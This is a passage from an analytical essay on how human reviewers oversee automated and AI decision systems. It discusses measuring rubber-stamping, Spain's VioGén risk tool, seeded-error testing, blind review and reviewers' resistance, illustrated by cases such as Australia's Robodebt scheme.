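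| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on the feedback they had written | Tutors valued it. One wanted comments more often and in real time |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Got little attention. One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to the student in a conversation | Made some interventions more direct, but did little to connect tutors with students, who were anonymous and couldn't reply |
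| AI behaviour change | Turned recurring feedback into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to explain less context and give less away in its hints | Made the purpose of reviewing clearer, but tutors wanted continuing changes and still couldn't always see their influence |

If every tutor uses the conversation filter to pick the most interesting conversations, nobody may read the boring ones, where the assistant can also make mistakes. A benefits office couldn't let its reviewer skip files this way unless it accepted that some would go unchecked.

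In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery between the two workshops, which included getting feedback and having clear goals. But all except one rated the work as no more sociable than before, even though they had praised peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suspect that a little contact made tutors more aware of how little they had.

The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues call this an oversight problem rather than an interface problem, because the tutors had no continuous link from their feedback to the assistant's behaviour and on to the students. The lecturer sensibly wanted to see how good the feedback was before letting it affect students, so it changed the assistant only once in three months. The tutors could choose how to review but had very little power over the result, so their doubts were largely justified.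 A message thanking them for improving the assistant would have been false for the first eight weeks, when nothing they wrote had altered it.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. They gave contradictory feedback, noticed this and asked for common guidance. One said the feedback felt "like giving an opinion". Better software can show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the course has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until then, a tutor can't be sure whether she has corrected an error or expressed a preference. The benefits reviewer has less of this problem, because the benefit rules often determine whether a file is wrong.

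The study had only eight participants, so the researchers ran no statistical tests. It had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new software for only about three weeks. They received all six changes at once, just as their own coursework was probably getting heavier. Most importantly, the researchers didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. The study is good evidence of how oversight work can come to feel pointless, but it can't establish that the tutors became less vigilant.

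### Pay, duty and monitoring as substitutes

Many people do careful work that they find meaningless, so an organisation might reasonably ask whether it needs to give reviewers a sense of purpose. It could instead pay them for accuracy, rely on their professionalism or check up on them.

Pay is generally a good way to motivate effort. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared 18 versions of an effort task and found that psychological motivators worked, but less well than money. Even very low pay didn't undermine effort. Pay is harder to use in a benefits office, where the easy things to count are files closed and overrides made. Paying per file would reward skimming, and paying per override would reward stopping sound files. The office would have to pay for errors caught, which requires finding out which recommendations were wrong.

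The bonus might also have to be large. In the earlier illustration, 3% of files are wrong, a check finds 60% of errors and each check takes three minutes. A reviewer who cared nothing about claimants would check only if each error she caught earned her more than 167 minutes' pay, or about €56 at €20 an hour. Pay and meaning can also work together. Grant's callers already earned more if they raised more, and meeting the student still seemed to motivate them. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy, but they still spent less time on each application when they had the better AI.

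The letter-search experiment gives some support to the idea that professional duty can protect the quality of work that seems pointless. Students whose sheets the experimenter ignored could easily have claimed payment for work they hadn't done. These students completed fewer sheets, but Ariely and colleagues found no cheating when they examined the sheets afterwards. The researchers couldn't check the sheets that had been shredded. The Dutch physicians who objected to the disability decree also didn't seem to re-examine claimants any less rigorously.

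But a professional's sense of duty may not extend to checking software. One tutor said that the review "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor", because tutors are there to help students. A caseworker may feel a strong duty to the claimant across her desk but little duty to check a file that an AI system has already decided. Contractors who don't belong to a profession may feel even less of this duty. Stressing a job's importance also helps some people more than others. In *The significance of task significance*, the benefit depended on how conscientious the callers were and how much they valued helping others.

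Monitoring is the most serious rival explanation for the experimental results. Chandler and Kapelner's workers may have become careless because nobody would check their labels. If so, checking might have kept them careful even if nobody had mentioned cancer. Content moderation companies check their reviewers' decisions closely, so they offer a better test of how far checking can keep people careful. Ariely and colleagues add that being checked can make work feel more meaningful if people take it as interest in what they do. Their most productive students were those whose sheets the experimenter examined and filed.

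To catch careless approvals, an auditor has to find out which of the reviewer's files were wrong. The office can then use the same findings to tell the reviewer which of her overrides were right.

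## Rubber-stamping and how to tell it from justified agreement

A careful reviewer whose AI system is nearly always right will approve nearly all of its recommendations, but so will a reviewer who has stopped reading the files, and their approval logs will look the same. Managers who treat all high agreement as rubber-stamping will accuse careful reviewers and push them to override sound recommendations, while managers who treat it as proof of a good system won't notice when reviewers have stopped checking.

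Justified agreement differs from rubber-stamping in that approval depends on the recommendation being right. A rubber-stamper may still reject some recommendations. If she overrides three randomly chosen files a day to look busy, a claimant still learns nothing from her approvals about whether the decision is right.

### One number and three unknowns

Let e be the share of the AI system's recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and overrides, and f the share of sound recommendations that she overrides by mistake. (In signal detection theory, h is the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate.) Her overrides consist of the errors she catches, e × h, and the sound files she stops, (1 − e) × f. She agrees with the system on all the rest:

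agreement rate = 1 − [e × h + (1 − e) × f]

Rubber-stamping means that a reviewer rejects wrong outputs at the same rate as correct ones (h = f). Her agreement rate is then 1 − h, which doesn't depend on the AI system's error rate, e, so it would stay the same if the system made half as many errors or twice as many.

The table applies the formula to five reviewers in the benefits office, where three recommendations in 100 are wrong.

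| Reviewer | h | f | Agreement rate | Errors caught (of 3) | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 97.0% | 3 | 100% |
| Careful but fallible | 60% | 2% | 96.3% | 1.8 | 48% |
| Overrides three files at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% | 0.09 | 3% |
| Overrides three sound files | 0% | 3.1% | 97.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | No overrides |

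Three of the five reviewers agree with the system on exactly 97% of files. One catches every error, one catches an error about every eleven days, and one catches none. The careful but fallible reviewer has the lowest agreement rate, but it differs from the random overrider's by less than one file a day. A manager who knew that 3% of recommendations were wrong still couldn't tell these reviewers apart by their agreement rates. An agreement rate of 97% is consistent with any value of h, as long as f is lower when h is higher.

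Setting a target override rate makes things worse. If the office expects its reviewers to override about 3% of files, the easiest way to comply is to pick three of every hundred arbitrarily.

The agreement rate does put a ceiling on h, the share of an AI system's errors that reviewers correct, because reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides. That ceiling is the override rate divided by e, the system's error rate. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers override 1% of its outputs, at least nine in ten errors get through. The Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, so if even 5% of profiles were wrong, they corrected at most 12% of the wrong ones. Calculating the ceiling requires a separate estimate of e, which the log of approvals can't provide.

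### VioGén and the 95% figure

VioGén, the software Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, has become a standard example of rubber-stamping. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software weights the answers, adds them up and assigns a level of risk, which determines how much protection she gets, from occasional calls to round-the-clock surveillance. VioGén is a statistical formula that doesn't learn from new cases, but the officer is in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI system's output.

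Critics usually cite a finding that officers keep the software's score about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also dates the figure to 2014. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes it to the Eticas audit and concludes from it that human oversight "becomes a formality". The ministry has revised the questions and the formula since 2014, but the figure may not have changed much. Officials gave much the same figure to the *New York Times* for a 2024 investigation, which the Malaysian newspaper *The Star* republished.

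The rules explain part of the 95% agreement rate. Officers may raise a score but not lower it, according to the interior ministry's guide for police from before the recent reform (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020)). An officer who is sure a score is too high has to leave it unchanged, and this is logged as agreement. If 5% of scores were too low and another 10% too high, an officer who never made a mistake would change 5% and be logged as agreeing with 95%.

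Like the Polish counsellors, officers influence the result through the answers they enter. A conscientious officer might do her checking while filling in the form, spending two hours establishing whether the man has threatened suicide so that she ticks the right box, and then accept the score because it is sensible. An officer who ticks "not known" for half the questions and accepts the score leaves the same record of agreement.

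The rule may not always have held in practice. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which a Spanish court held the interior ministry liable for poor protection. The algorithm had rated a woman's risk as low, and the officers, without investigating further, recorded it as "no apreciado", the level below. They may have answered the questions again until the score fell, or the software may have let them lower it directly at the time. Either way, the change was in the wrong direction, so a lower agreement rate wouldn't necessarily have meant better protection.

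Officers left 95% of scores unchanged, so they raised at most 5%. If 10% of scores were too low, officers corrected at most half of those. If 3% were too low, they could have corrected them all and raised a few others out of caution. Nobody knows the true share, and it is hard even to define, because a low score still implies some chance of harm and isn't necessarily wrong when a woman is harmed again. According to the ministry, about 14% of women with a low score report being harmed again, as do about 8% of those with a negligible one.

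Officers may have been able to add more than they did. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2017 study by the tool's developers, which estimated that the software gives a higher score to a woman who is later attacked than to one who isn't between 65.8% and 80% of the time, where chance would be 50%. It therefore misranks at least one such pair in five, and officers can consider evidence that the form leaves out. But someone who follows a mediocre formula may still do better than someone who follows her instincts. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén, told the *New York Times* that the software could help a young, inexperienced officer detect the risk of future violence when seeing a woman who was attacked late at night.

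Officers also have practical reasons to leave a score alone. Each level comes with compulsory protection measures, so raising a score makes more work for a unit that may already be short-staffed. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women, according to a police union. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied on the automatic result more when the pandemic increased their workload. The developers also chose the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection, so an officer who accepts "low" may be accepting a staffing decision as well as an estimate of danger.

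### Fifty-five women out of 98

The homicide figures are the most serious evidence against the system, and writers often misreport them. The ministry counts 247 women killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment between 2007 and the time of the investigation. It declined to disclose their scores. The *New York Times* instead reviewed reports from a Spanish judicial agency that gave the scores of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom had been scored as negligible or low risk.

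Sanz Gallardo, citing another organisation's summary, gives the figure as 55 out of 247. That mistake lowers the share from 56% to 22% and makes VioGén look much better than it does in the reviewed cases.

The correct figure needs to be compared with the share of all active cases at the two lowest levels, which was 87% to 94% between 2015 and 2021, according to the statistics in the Eticas audit. If the scores were unrelated to homicide, about nine in ten of the women killed should have been at those levels, but in the reviewed cases fewer than six in ten were. So the scores seem to contain some information about who is in mortal danger, though the comparison is rough because the 98 cases cover a longer period. An earlier leaked document counted 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their aggressor. Fourteen of them had been at the lowest levels, which is what one would expect from a score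 unrelated to homicide, but 15 cases are too few to settle the question. In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation that checks specifically for signs of lethal danger and can raise a woman's level automatically.

The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. Homicide is also very rare, at about three in 10,000 of the women assessed, so even an excellent officer would fail to foresee most of these deaths. A more basic problem with judging officers by these deaths is that nobody can tell from a low score whether the officer read the evidence and agreed with the score, or never looked at the evidence.

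An individual case can reveal more than an agreement rate. Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid in January 2022, after he had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The software rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the *New York Times* that the police never interviewed them. Nobody interviewed staff at her children's school either, though they had seen signs of trouble. Hemid was tired and wanted to end her interview and go home. The officers may well have thought about the score, but they accepted it without seeking the evidence her neighbours could have given them. Their decision still counts towards the agreement rate in the same way as a well-founded one.

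### What the 2025 reform changed

The Ministerio del Interior replaced the system with VioGén 2 under its *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on 30 June that year. The change abolished the "no apreciado" level because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks, leaving four levels, from low to extreme. Police must also enter more information, and some women receive a personalised protection plan, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

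Sanz Gallardo regards the reform as an expansion of human oversight, and the instruction states that the officer takes the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. But officers can still only raise a score, on the basis of indications that the form doesn't cover. The reform may also increase the agreement rate without changing how officers work. In 2021, 45% of active cases were at the level that no longer exists. An officer who would once have raised a woman's score from that level to "low" now finds it already at "low", so the log records agreement.

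In December 2026 the acting interior minister announced a new VioGén risk assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). According to Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, the ministry has been analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders to prepare the assessment, and the next government will have to introduce it. The new indicators should make the scores more accurate, but they won't show whether officers notice when a score is wrong.

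### Confirming a facial recognition match

Police who use facial recognition also have to check the software's suggestions. The software compares a face, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones. A detective then decides whether any of them shows the right person.

The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 on one such confirmation in New York. In February, a woman told police that a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall had exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building. The software returned several candidates, including Trevis Williams. A detective showed the woman a set of photographs that included his, and she picked him. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. Police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

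A wrong match could easily pass the photo line-up, which therefore had a low h in the formula. The software had searched a large database for faces like the one on camera, so any candidate it returned was likely to resemble the culprit, and a witness might well pick him because of that resemblance. Williams's height was a much better test because the software hadn't used it, and it clearly suggested he was not the culprit.

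One arrest can't establish how often detectives confirm wrong matches. A *Washington Post* investigation published in January 2025 suggests that weak confirmation is not unusual. The *Post* obtained detailed records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The records are still a poor basis for calculating h, because wrongful arrests come to light when the person arrested has an alibi and a lawyer, and matches that detectives sensibly reject usually leave no trace outside the department.

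### Seeded errors

To measure h directly, an organisation needs cases where it already knows the output is wrong, which it can create by seeding errors. The benefits office might take a closed file, move a comma in the claimant's income, attach a recommendation to stop the benefit and add the file to the reviewer's queue. The software records her decision and always withdraws the file before it can affect anyone.

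For decades, airports have tested X-ray screeners with threat image projection, in which the machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was a test and whether she caught it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) advises airports to combine results from many images before judging anyone, and to use a large library of threats that resemble what screeners are supposed to find. Some images are much harder than others because of the object's angle or the clutter around it, so a screener can get a bad score through bad luck.

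Suppose the benefits office seeds one error each working day, and after ten weeks its reviewer has caught 30 out of 50, a catch rate of 60%. With only 50 cases, chance could easily have moved the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

That interval is wide, but it still rules out rubber-stamping. If her approvals didn't depend on whether the recommendation was right, she would override seeded errors about as often as other recommendations, which is less than 4% of the time. A colleague who caught 2 of the 50 seeded errors would have an interval of roughly 1% to 13%, and the office would have good reason to worry about her.

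Fifty cases are too few to detect smaller changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 50%, the office would need nearly 400 seeded errors before the change and as many after it. At one seeded error a day each, ten reviewers would get through each set in eight weeks, but a single reviewer would take more than a year and a half. Seeding is therefore better for tracking a whole office than for ranking individual reviewers.

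The catch rate also means little without f, because a reviewer who overrode every file would catch all 50. The office has to check how she handles sound files too, and it can't assume that every ordinary file in her queue is sound.

The catch rate for seeded errors may differ from the rate for real ones, because the office can only plant mistakes it has thought of. If it plants misplaced commas and the AI system's worst fault is misreading a rule about shared custody, a 60% catch rate doesn't show how often reviewers catch the custody errors. Seeding also changes the vigilance it is meant to measure. One extra error a day raises the number a reviewer sees from three to four, which should make her a little more alert, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. Telling her about the seeding probably has a larger effect. An office that wants vigilance will welcome this, but the measured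 rate then applies to reviewers who know they are being tested.

Over time, reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded cases and tell their colleagues how. An inserted X-ray image can have odd edges, and images from a small library soon repeat. In a benefits office, the sign might be a file with no correspondence, a claimant whose phone number doesn't work, or an error that arrives every morning at about ten. A reviewer who knows these signs can catch 90% of seeded errors without reading any other files, and the office will mistake her high score for evidence of careful review.

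Several precautions help. The office can copy errors that the AI system has actually made, change one detail in an otherwise ordinary file, vary the timing and retire each case after a few uses. It should also compare the catch rate on seeded errors with the catch rate on real ones that turn up later, through claimants' appeals for instance. If reviewers catch 85% of the seeded errors but only 30% of those that led to successful appeals, they have probably learned to spot the tests. (Some gap is natural, because an error that the reviewer catches never reaches an appeal.)

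A reviewer who lets a seeded error through may not have seen it, or may have seen it and not dared to override. To tell which, the office could let reviewers mark a file as doubtful without changing the result or justifying themselves. If a reviewer marks 30 of the 50 seeded errors but overrides only 5, the problem is her authority to override rather than her attention.

### Blind second review

Another way to find real errors is to have a second person decide the same case without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, because people drift towards a decision they have already seen. With VioGén, for example, a judge who considers a restraining order is supposed to be a separate safeguard. But in 2016, a judge in Seville refused one to Stefany González Escarraman, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's clean record. About a month later, her husband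 killed her. The judge was the second official to agree with the software, but that agreement added little because it rested on the score.

Blind review includes errors that nobody at the office would have thought to plant, but it is slow because most of the files it covers contain no error. About 1.2% of the careful but fallible reviewer's approvals are wrong, compared with 3% of a rubber-stamper's. An auditor would have to re-examine roughly 1,000 approved files from each reviewer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 15 minutes a file, that would take about 500 hours, while preparing 50 seeded errors takes a few hours.

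The second reviewer makes mistakes too, but the overlap between two people's findings can correct for some of them. Suppose both review the same 1,000 files independently. The first catches 18 errors, and the second catches 20, including 12 that the first also caught. The first reviewer's catch rate is therefore about 60%, and if her 18 errors are about 60% of the total, there are around 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than average for the other. But both are likely to miss the subtle errors, so the true number of errors is probably higher and the true catch rate lower.

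Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggested to the *New York Times* that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. Every case would then include a blind first judgement. If an officer writes "low" and then sees that the machine's rating is also "low", the agreement reflects the officer's own judgement rather than deference to the machine. If the office records both steps, it can also see how often people change their first judgement and whether they were right to.

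### How long a case takes

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, because the software usually records it. It works best as a minimum threshold. If a claimant's documents take a minute to open and read, a reviewer who closes the file after eight seconds can't have examined them. *ProPublica* reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by its software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a claim, so we can conclude that the doctors weren't reading them without auditing the claims themselves.

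Review times above the minimum are much weaker evidence of how carefully someone checked a file. A reviewer may quickly and correctly approve an obviously sound file, or leave a file open while doing something else. The programmers who missed silent defects in AI-written code spent nearly six minutes on a task. If an office requires three minutes per file, it ensures only that each file stays open that long.

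The variation in her review times is more informative than the average. Someone scrutinising files should slow down when documents conflict or a field is blank, whereas a rubber-stamper has no reason to. The office could test this with its seeded errors. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on each file, whether it is sound or contains a seeded error, probably hasn't noticed any difference. If she spends four minutes on the files with seeded errors and then approves them, she has noticed something, and the office should ask her why she approved them.

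### Whether overrides are right

A reviewer makes few overrides, so the office can afford to check them all. The careful but fallible reviewer makes about 75 a month. The share of her overrides that are right is

e × h ÷ [e × h + (1 − e) × f]

If she is rubber-stamping, h equals f, and the share of her overrides that are correct equals e, the AI system's own error rate. In the benefits office that is 3%, the same as overriding files at random. The careful reviewer is right in 48% of her overrides. Although more than half of them are mistakes, she is 16 times as accurate as chance, and she helps the claimants if a mistaken override leads only to a second look at a sound file. Her overrides still need checking, because in some settings overrides have made decisions worse overall.

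The accuracy of a reviewer's overrides reflects only the errors she acts on. If the system makes three mistakes a day and she overrides the most glaring one but ignores the other two, she has a perfect record. If the office rewards only accurate overrides, reviewers will learn to override only when they are certain. The office also needs to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, using deliberately planted errors or blind review.

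The accuracy of overrides could help show whether officers who accept 95% of VioGén's scores are rubber-stamping them or agreeing with good reason. By January 2025 the ministry had recorded more than 7.1 million risk assessments. If officers changed 5% of them, the ministry has records of around 350,000 overrides. Researchers could take women with the same original score and compare later attacks on those whose level an officer raised with attacks on those whose level stayed the same. Extra protection should reduce attacks on the first group, so if those women were still attacked more often, officers must have seen danger that the form had missed. Equal rates could mean that the protection worked or that officers had picked women more or less at random. To tell which, researchers would need to know what each officer wrote when raising the score. As of the 2024 investigation, the government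 had refused to open the algorithm to outside audit and hadn't released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

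## Resistance: overriding, working around and objecting

Some reviewers who find their oversight role pointless resist the AI system, openly or quietly, rather than approving everything. They clearly still care about something, but it may not be the system's errors, because people can oppose an AI system for reasons that have little to do with which of its outputs are wrong.

### Five forms of resistance

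In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of changing it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them put off leaving and keep complaining for longer. Later researchers added neglect, which means staying but making less effort, as a disengaged reviewer does.

Suppose the benefits office's AI system wrongly recommends stopping payments whenever a claimant's address field is blank. A reviewer who knows about the fault could resist in at least five ways.

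| Form | What she does | What the office's records show | In Hirschman's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open override | Rejects the recommendation | A disagreement with her name on it | Voice, about one file |
| Hidden workaround | Types the office's own address into the field, so that the system recommends payment | An agreement | Neither voice nor exit |
| Foot-dragging | Leaves such files at the bottom of the queue | A delay | Close to neglect |
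| Formal objection | Reports the fault to her manager, her union or a regulator | A complaint | Voice, about the system |
| Exit | Transfers or resigns | A vacancy | Exit |

The workaround may be the best of the five for the claimant whose file she has open. It takes seconds, needs no justification and gives her supervisor nothing to reverse. But the supplier never learns of the fault, and a claimant whose file goes to a different reviewer loses his money. False entries also stay in the database, where developers may use them to build the next version. In *Predict and surveil*, a review of a book by the American sociologist Sarah Brayne, La Fors quotes Brayne's remark that "the practice of resistance shapes future data". Some Polish counsellors used a similar workaround, steering profiles through the answers they ticked.

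Resignations damage oversight more slowly. Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the complaints it most needs. If the two reviewers who worry about blank addresses resign, the office's agreement rate will rise, and a manager might mistake that for an improvement.

Objections can fail even when managers welcome them. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where they became the accepted dissenters. Their colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and could discount the doubts because they knew in advance who would raise them. A benefits office could treat a reviewer who keeps complaining about blank addresses the same way.

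### What turns alienation into opposition

*Law enforcement and policy alienation* (2015), a chapter by the criminologist Kim Loyens, applies the theory of policy alienation to detectives and labour inspectors in Belgium who deal with human exploitation. These officers can become frustrated and feel powerless because offenders find ways round the rules while the officers' legal powers stay limited. Enforcing the law can also seem meaningless to them, because laws meant to end human misery may add to the victims' distress.

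Some detectives dealt with these feelings by telling themselves that they were doing their job and that every agency had its own responsibilities, as Loyens reports in *How police detectives deal with policy alienation* (2016). A benefits reviewer could likewise tell herself that her job is to look at the files and that the appeals tribunal will deal with any error she misses. That may keep her working steadily, but it also gives her an excuse not to object.

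Loyens found more active responses in earlier research. For *Rule bending by morally disengaged detectives* (Loyens, 2014), she spent almost 300 hours observing two police investigation teams and interviewed 20 people. They described 400 dilemmas, 25 of which were about whether to follow a rule. One detective considered leaving a suspect without handcuffs, and another considered giving a personal phone number to a potential source, both hoping to get information. They felt that a successful investigation would justify it, and nobody who disapproved was present. In two similar situations where disapproving colleagues were present, the detectives didn't consider bending the rules.

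Loyens presents these findings as hypotheses, and to protect the detectives she doesn't reveal which of them broke a rule. The rules also had nothing to do with AI. But if reviewers behave similarly, how they resist will depend on what their office monitors. An office that scrutinises every override but never checks data entry would get fewer overrides and more workarounds.

Officials also resist systems that threaten their own position. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) draws on fieldwork in a large American police department and a criminal court, where supporters of predictive tools described them as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Police officers and legal professionals resented the tools, partly because they feared losing skills and partly because they expected managers to watch them more closely. They responded by foot-dragging and obscuring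 data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools move discretion to parts of the organisation where it is less visible, and therefore less accountable, rather than removing it.

In Brayne's research on the Los Angeles police, as described by di Bella (2020) in *Book Review*, officers kept their vehicle locators switched off, with their union's backing. Some entered false information into the equipment in their cars, and some tore off the antennae for voice recorders. They knew from experience how easily an organisation can reuse surveillance data for a new purpose, but Brayne saw no sign that they extended this concern to the residents they were watching. Their resistance protected the officers, and it would be a mistake to count it as oversight of the department's predictive software.

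Angèle Christin found that many judges and prosecutors didn't use the risk scores. One former prosecutor told her, "I'd prefer to look at actual behaviors" (Stanford News, *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice*, 2017). Her article *Algorithms in practice* lists foot-dragging, gaming and open critique among the ways that legal professionals limited the effect of algorithms on their work. Web journalists used the same tactics against software that tracked their readers.

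People can ignore a tool without objecting to it, for instance because they never see its output. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing risk tool that the state had introduced in 2020. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes earlier sociological work in which people rejected algorithms that threatened their power or discretion. In Pennsylvania, however, the causes were largely organisational: counties handled pre-sentence reports differently, years of opposition had led the sentencing commission to weaken the tool, and judges were poorly informed about it.

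Silence is just as hard to interpret. Søbjerg (2018), in *Benefit Fraud and Policy Alienation Among Civil Servants*, sent a questionnaire to 258 staff in a Danish municipality who had to report clients they suspected of benefit fraud. Only 148 (57%) replied, some of them incompletely, and Søbjerg reads this as a sign of significant alienation. But the staff may just have been busy, and Tummers's survey of Dutch mental healthcare professionals had an even lower response rate of 27%. Søbjerg's more useful findings are that staff thought the policy made sense for society but not for their own clients, and that their views depended heavily on their department. She concludes that department heads can influence how alienated their staff become.

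These cases suggest that an alienated AI reviewer is more likely to resist if she thinks something important is at stake, has allies and can act without being punished, though nobody has tested this directly. The Los Angeles officers had a union and spent hours in cars away from their managers. A contractor whose computer records every click has neither advantage, so she will probably comply or leave.

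A reviewer's response may also depend on what she is alienated from. In the midwife survey by Tummers and colleagues, alienation from work as a whole was associated with thoughts of leaving, but alienation from a single policy wasn't. A reviewer who still values her job but thinks the review procedure is a sham therefore has a reason to stay and argue. If she has stopped valuing the job too, she is more likely to neglect it or leave.

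### Social workers who didn't defer

Research on automation bias can give the impression that people nearly always do what a machine recommends. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 social workers about three tools for assessing risks to children, one in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored it, and only one deferred to it. (The numbers add up to more than 13 because two people fitted two categories.)

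Those who combined the two often used the tool as a check on themselves. One said that a high score on a case she had decided not to pursue made her look again. Another said that long experience in social work builds a high tolerance for neglect, and that tools made her more reflective. The one person who deferred to the tool proposed investigating a child with five risk flags, which may have been ordinary caution. Snow found nobody who would drop a case against their own judgement because of a low score.

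Two people given the same tool illustrate how having a say in improving it affects resistance. Both knew that its data were often out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result, and had once visited a school to discuss a high-risk child only to learn that the child had died. She ignored the tool. The other had joined a pilot project to make the data more current, and she used the tool while compensating for its faults. Two people can't prove a pattern, but Snow noticed more widely that those who ignored a tool tended to feel they had no way to improve it.

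Snow's interviews are good evidence that reviewers don't always defer, but they don't show that deference is rare. Two of the four sites weren't yet using their tool in everyday practice, so people there were describing what they expected to do. All the interviewees were describing their own behaviour, and few professionals would admit to following a computer blindly. Their employers had also asked them not to defer automatically, and one interviewee said that staff had instructions not to base a decision solely on the tool. The benefits reviewer gets a finished recommendation and a few minutes to check it, so she has less room for judgement than a social worker who gets a score and can visit the family.

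Combining a tool with human judgement doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Snow gave the social workers an imaginary case of a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance. She told them that in an almost identical case the week before, nobody had acted and the child was being abused. Several said this would make them more cautious with the boy. Snow interprets this as bias from a vivid memory, but accepts that it could also be a reasonable response to new evidence. By her count, seven of the nine people who combined the tool with their own judgement showed some form of bias.

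### The people who objected to Robodebt

Staff objected to Australia's Robodebt scheme before it started and while it was running. The scheme used automated income averaging, not AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what she had reported to the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. Unless she produced evidence to the contrary, the system could calculate a debt from the averages.

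The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, investigated what happened to the warnings. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with social security law. The government approved the scheme in 2015 without changing the law.

In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, and explained in detail how the new process was producing debts that people didn't owe. Officers like her had previously looked into discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. Officials discussed her concerns with her, but the department went on using averages.

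Terry Carney, a law professor who had served for decades on tribunals that heard welfare appeals, had the power to overturn individual debts. He ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone couldn't prove that a person owed money. The department didn't appeal, and the public never saw his reasoning because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. Later that year, the government didn't reappoint him.

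The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to concede in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had pursued more than 400,000 people.

The lawyers, Taylor and Carney all objected through the proper channels, and they were right. Their objections failed for reasons unrelated to vigilance. Taylor's was more useful than an override because she had identified the fault behind thousands of wrong debts, but nobody with authority over the scheme had to answer her. An outside body ended the scheme, as in Poland.

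A failed objection can also affect colleagues who hear about it. In the condition for checking a case, a colleague who sees a well-argued complaint change nothing has reason to lower a, her estimate of the chance that a correction will stand. If she thinks the complaint harmed the objector's career, she may also raise k, the personal burden of overriding. We can't tell from the Royal Commission's evidence how many staff kept quiet for these reasons, because inquiries mostly hear from people who spoke up.

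### Whether people override the right cases

Taylor was right about Robodebt, but resisters can also be wrong, so it matters which outputs they reject.

The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault distorted some risk scores, offers encouraging evidence. The hotline's tool scores each call from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the call a mandatory investigation, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have displayed.

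Workers overrode the "mandatory" label on 34% of the calls that had it and sent the rest for investigation. They overrode it 43% of the time when the label was wrong, so they weren't simply rubber-stamping. Still, that nine-point gap is modest for people who had heard the call and could look up the family's records.

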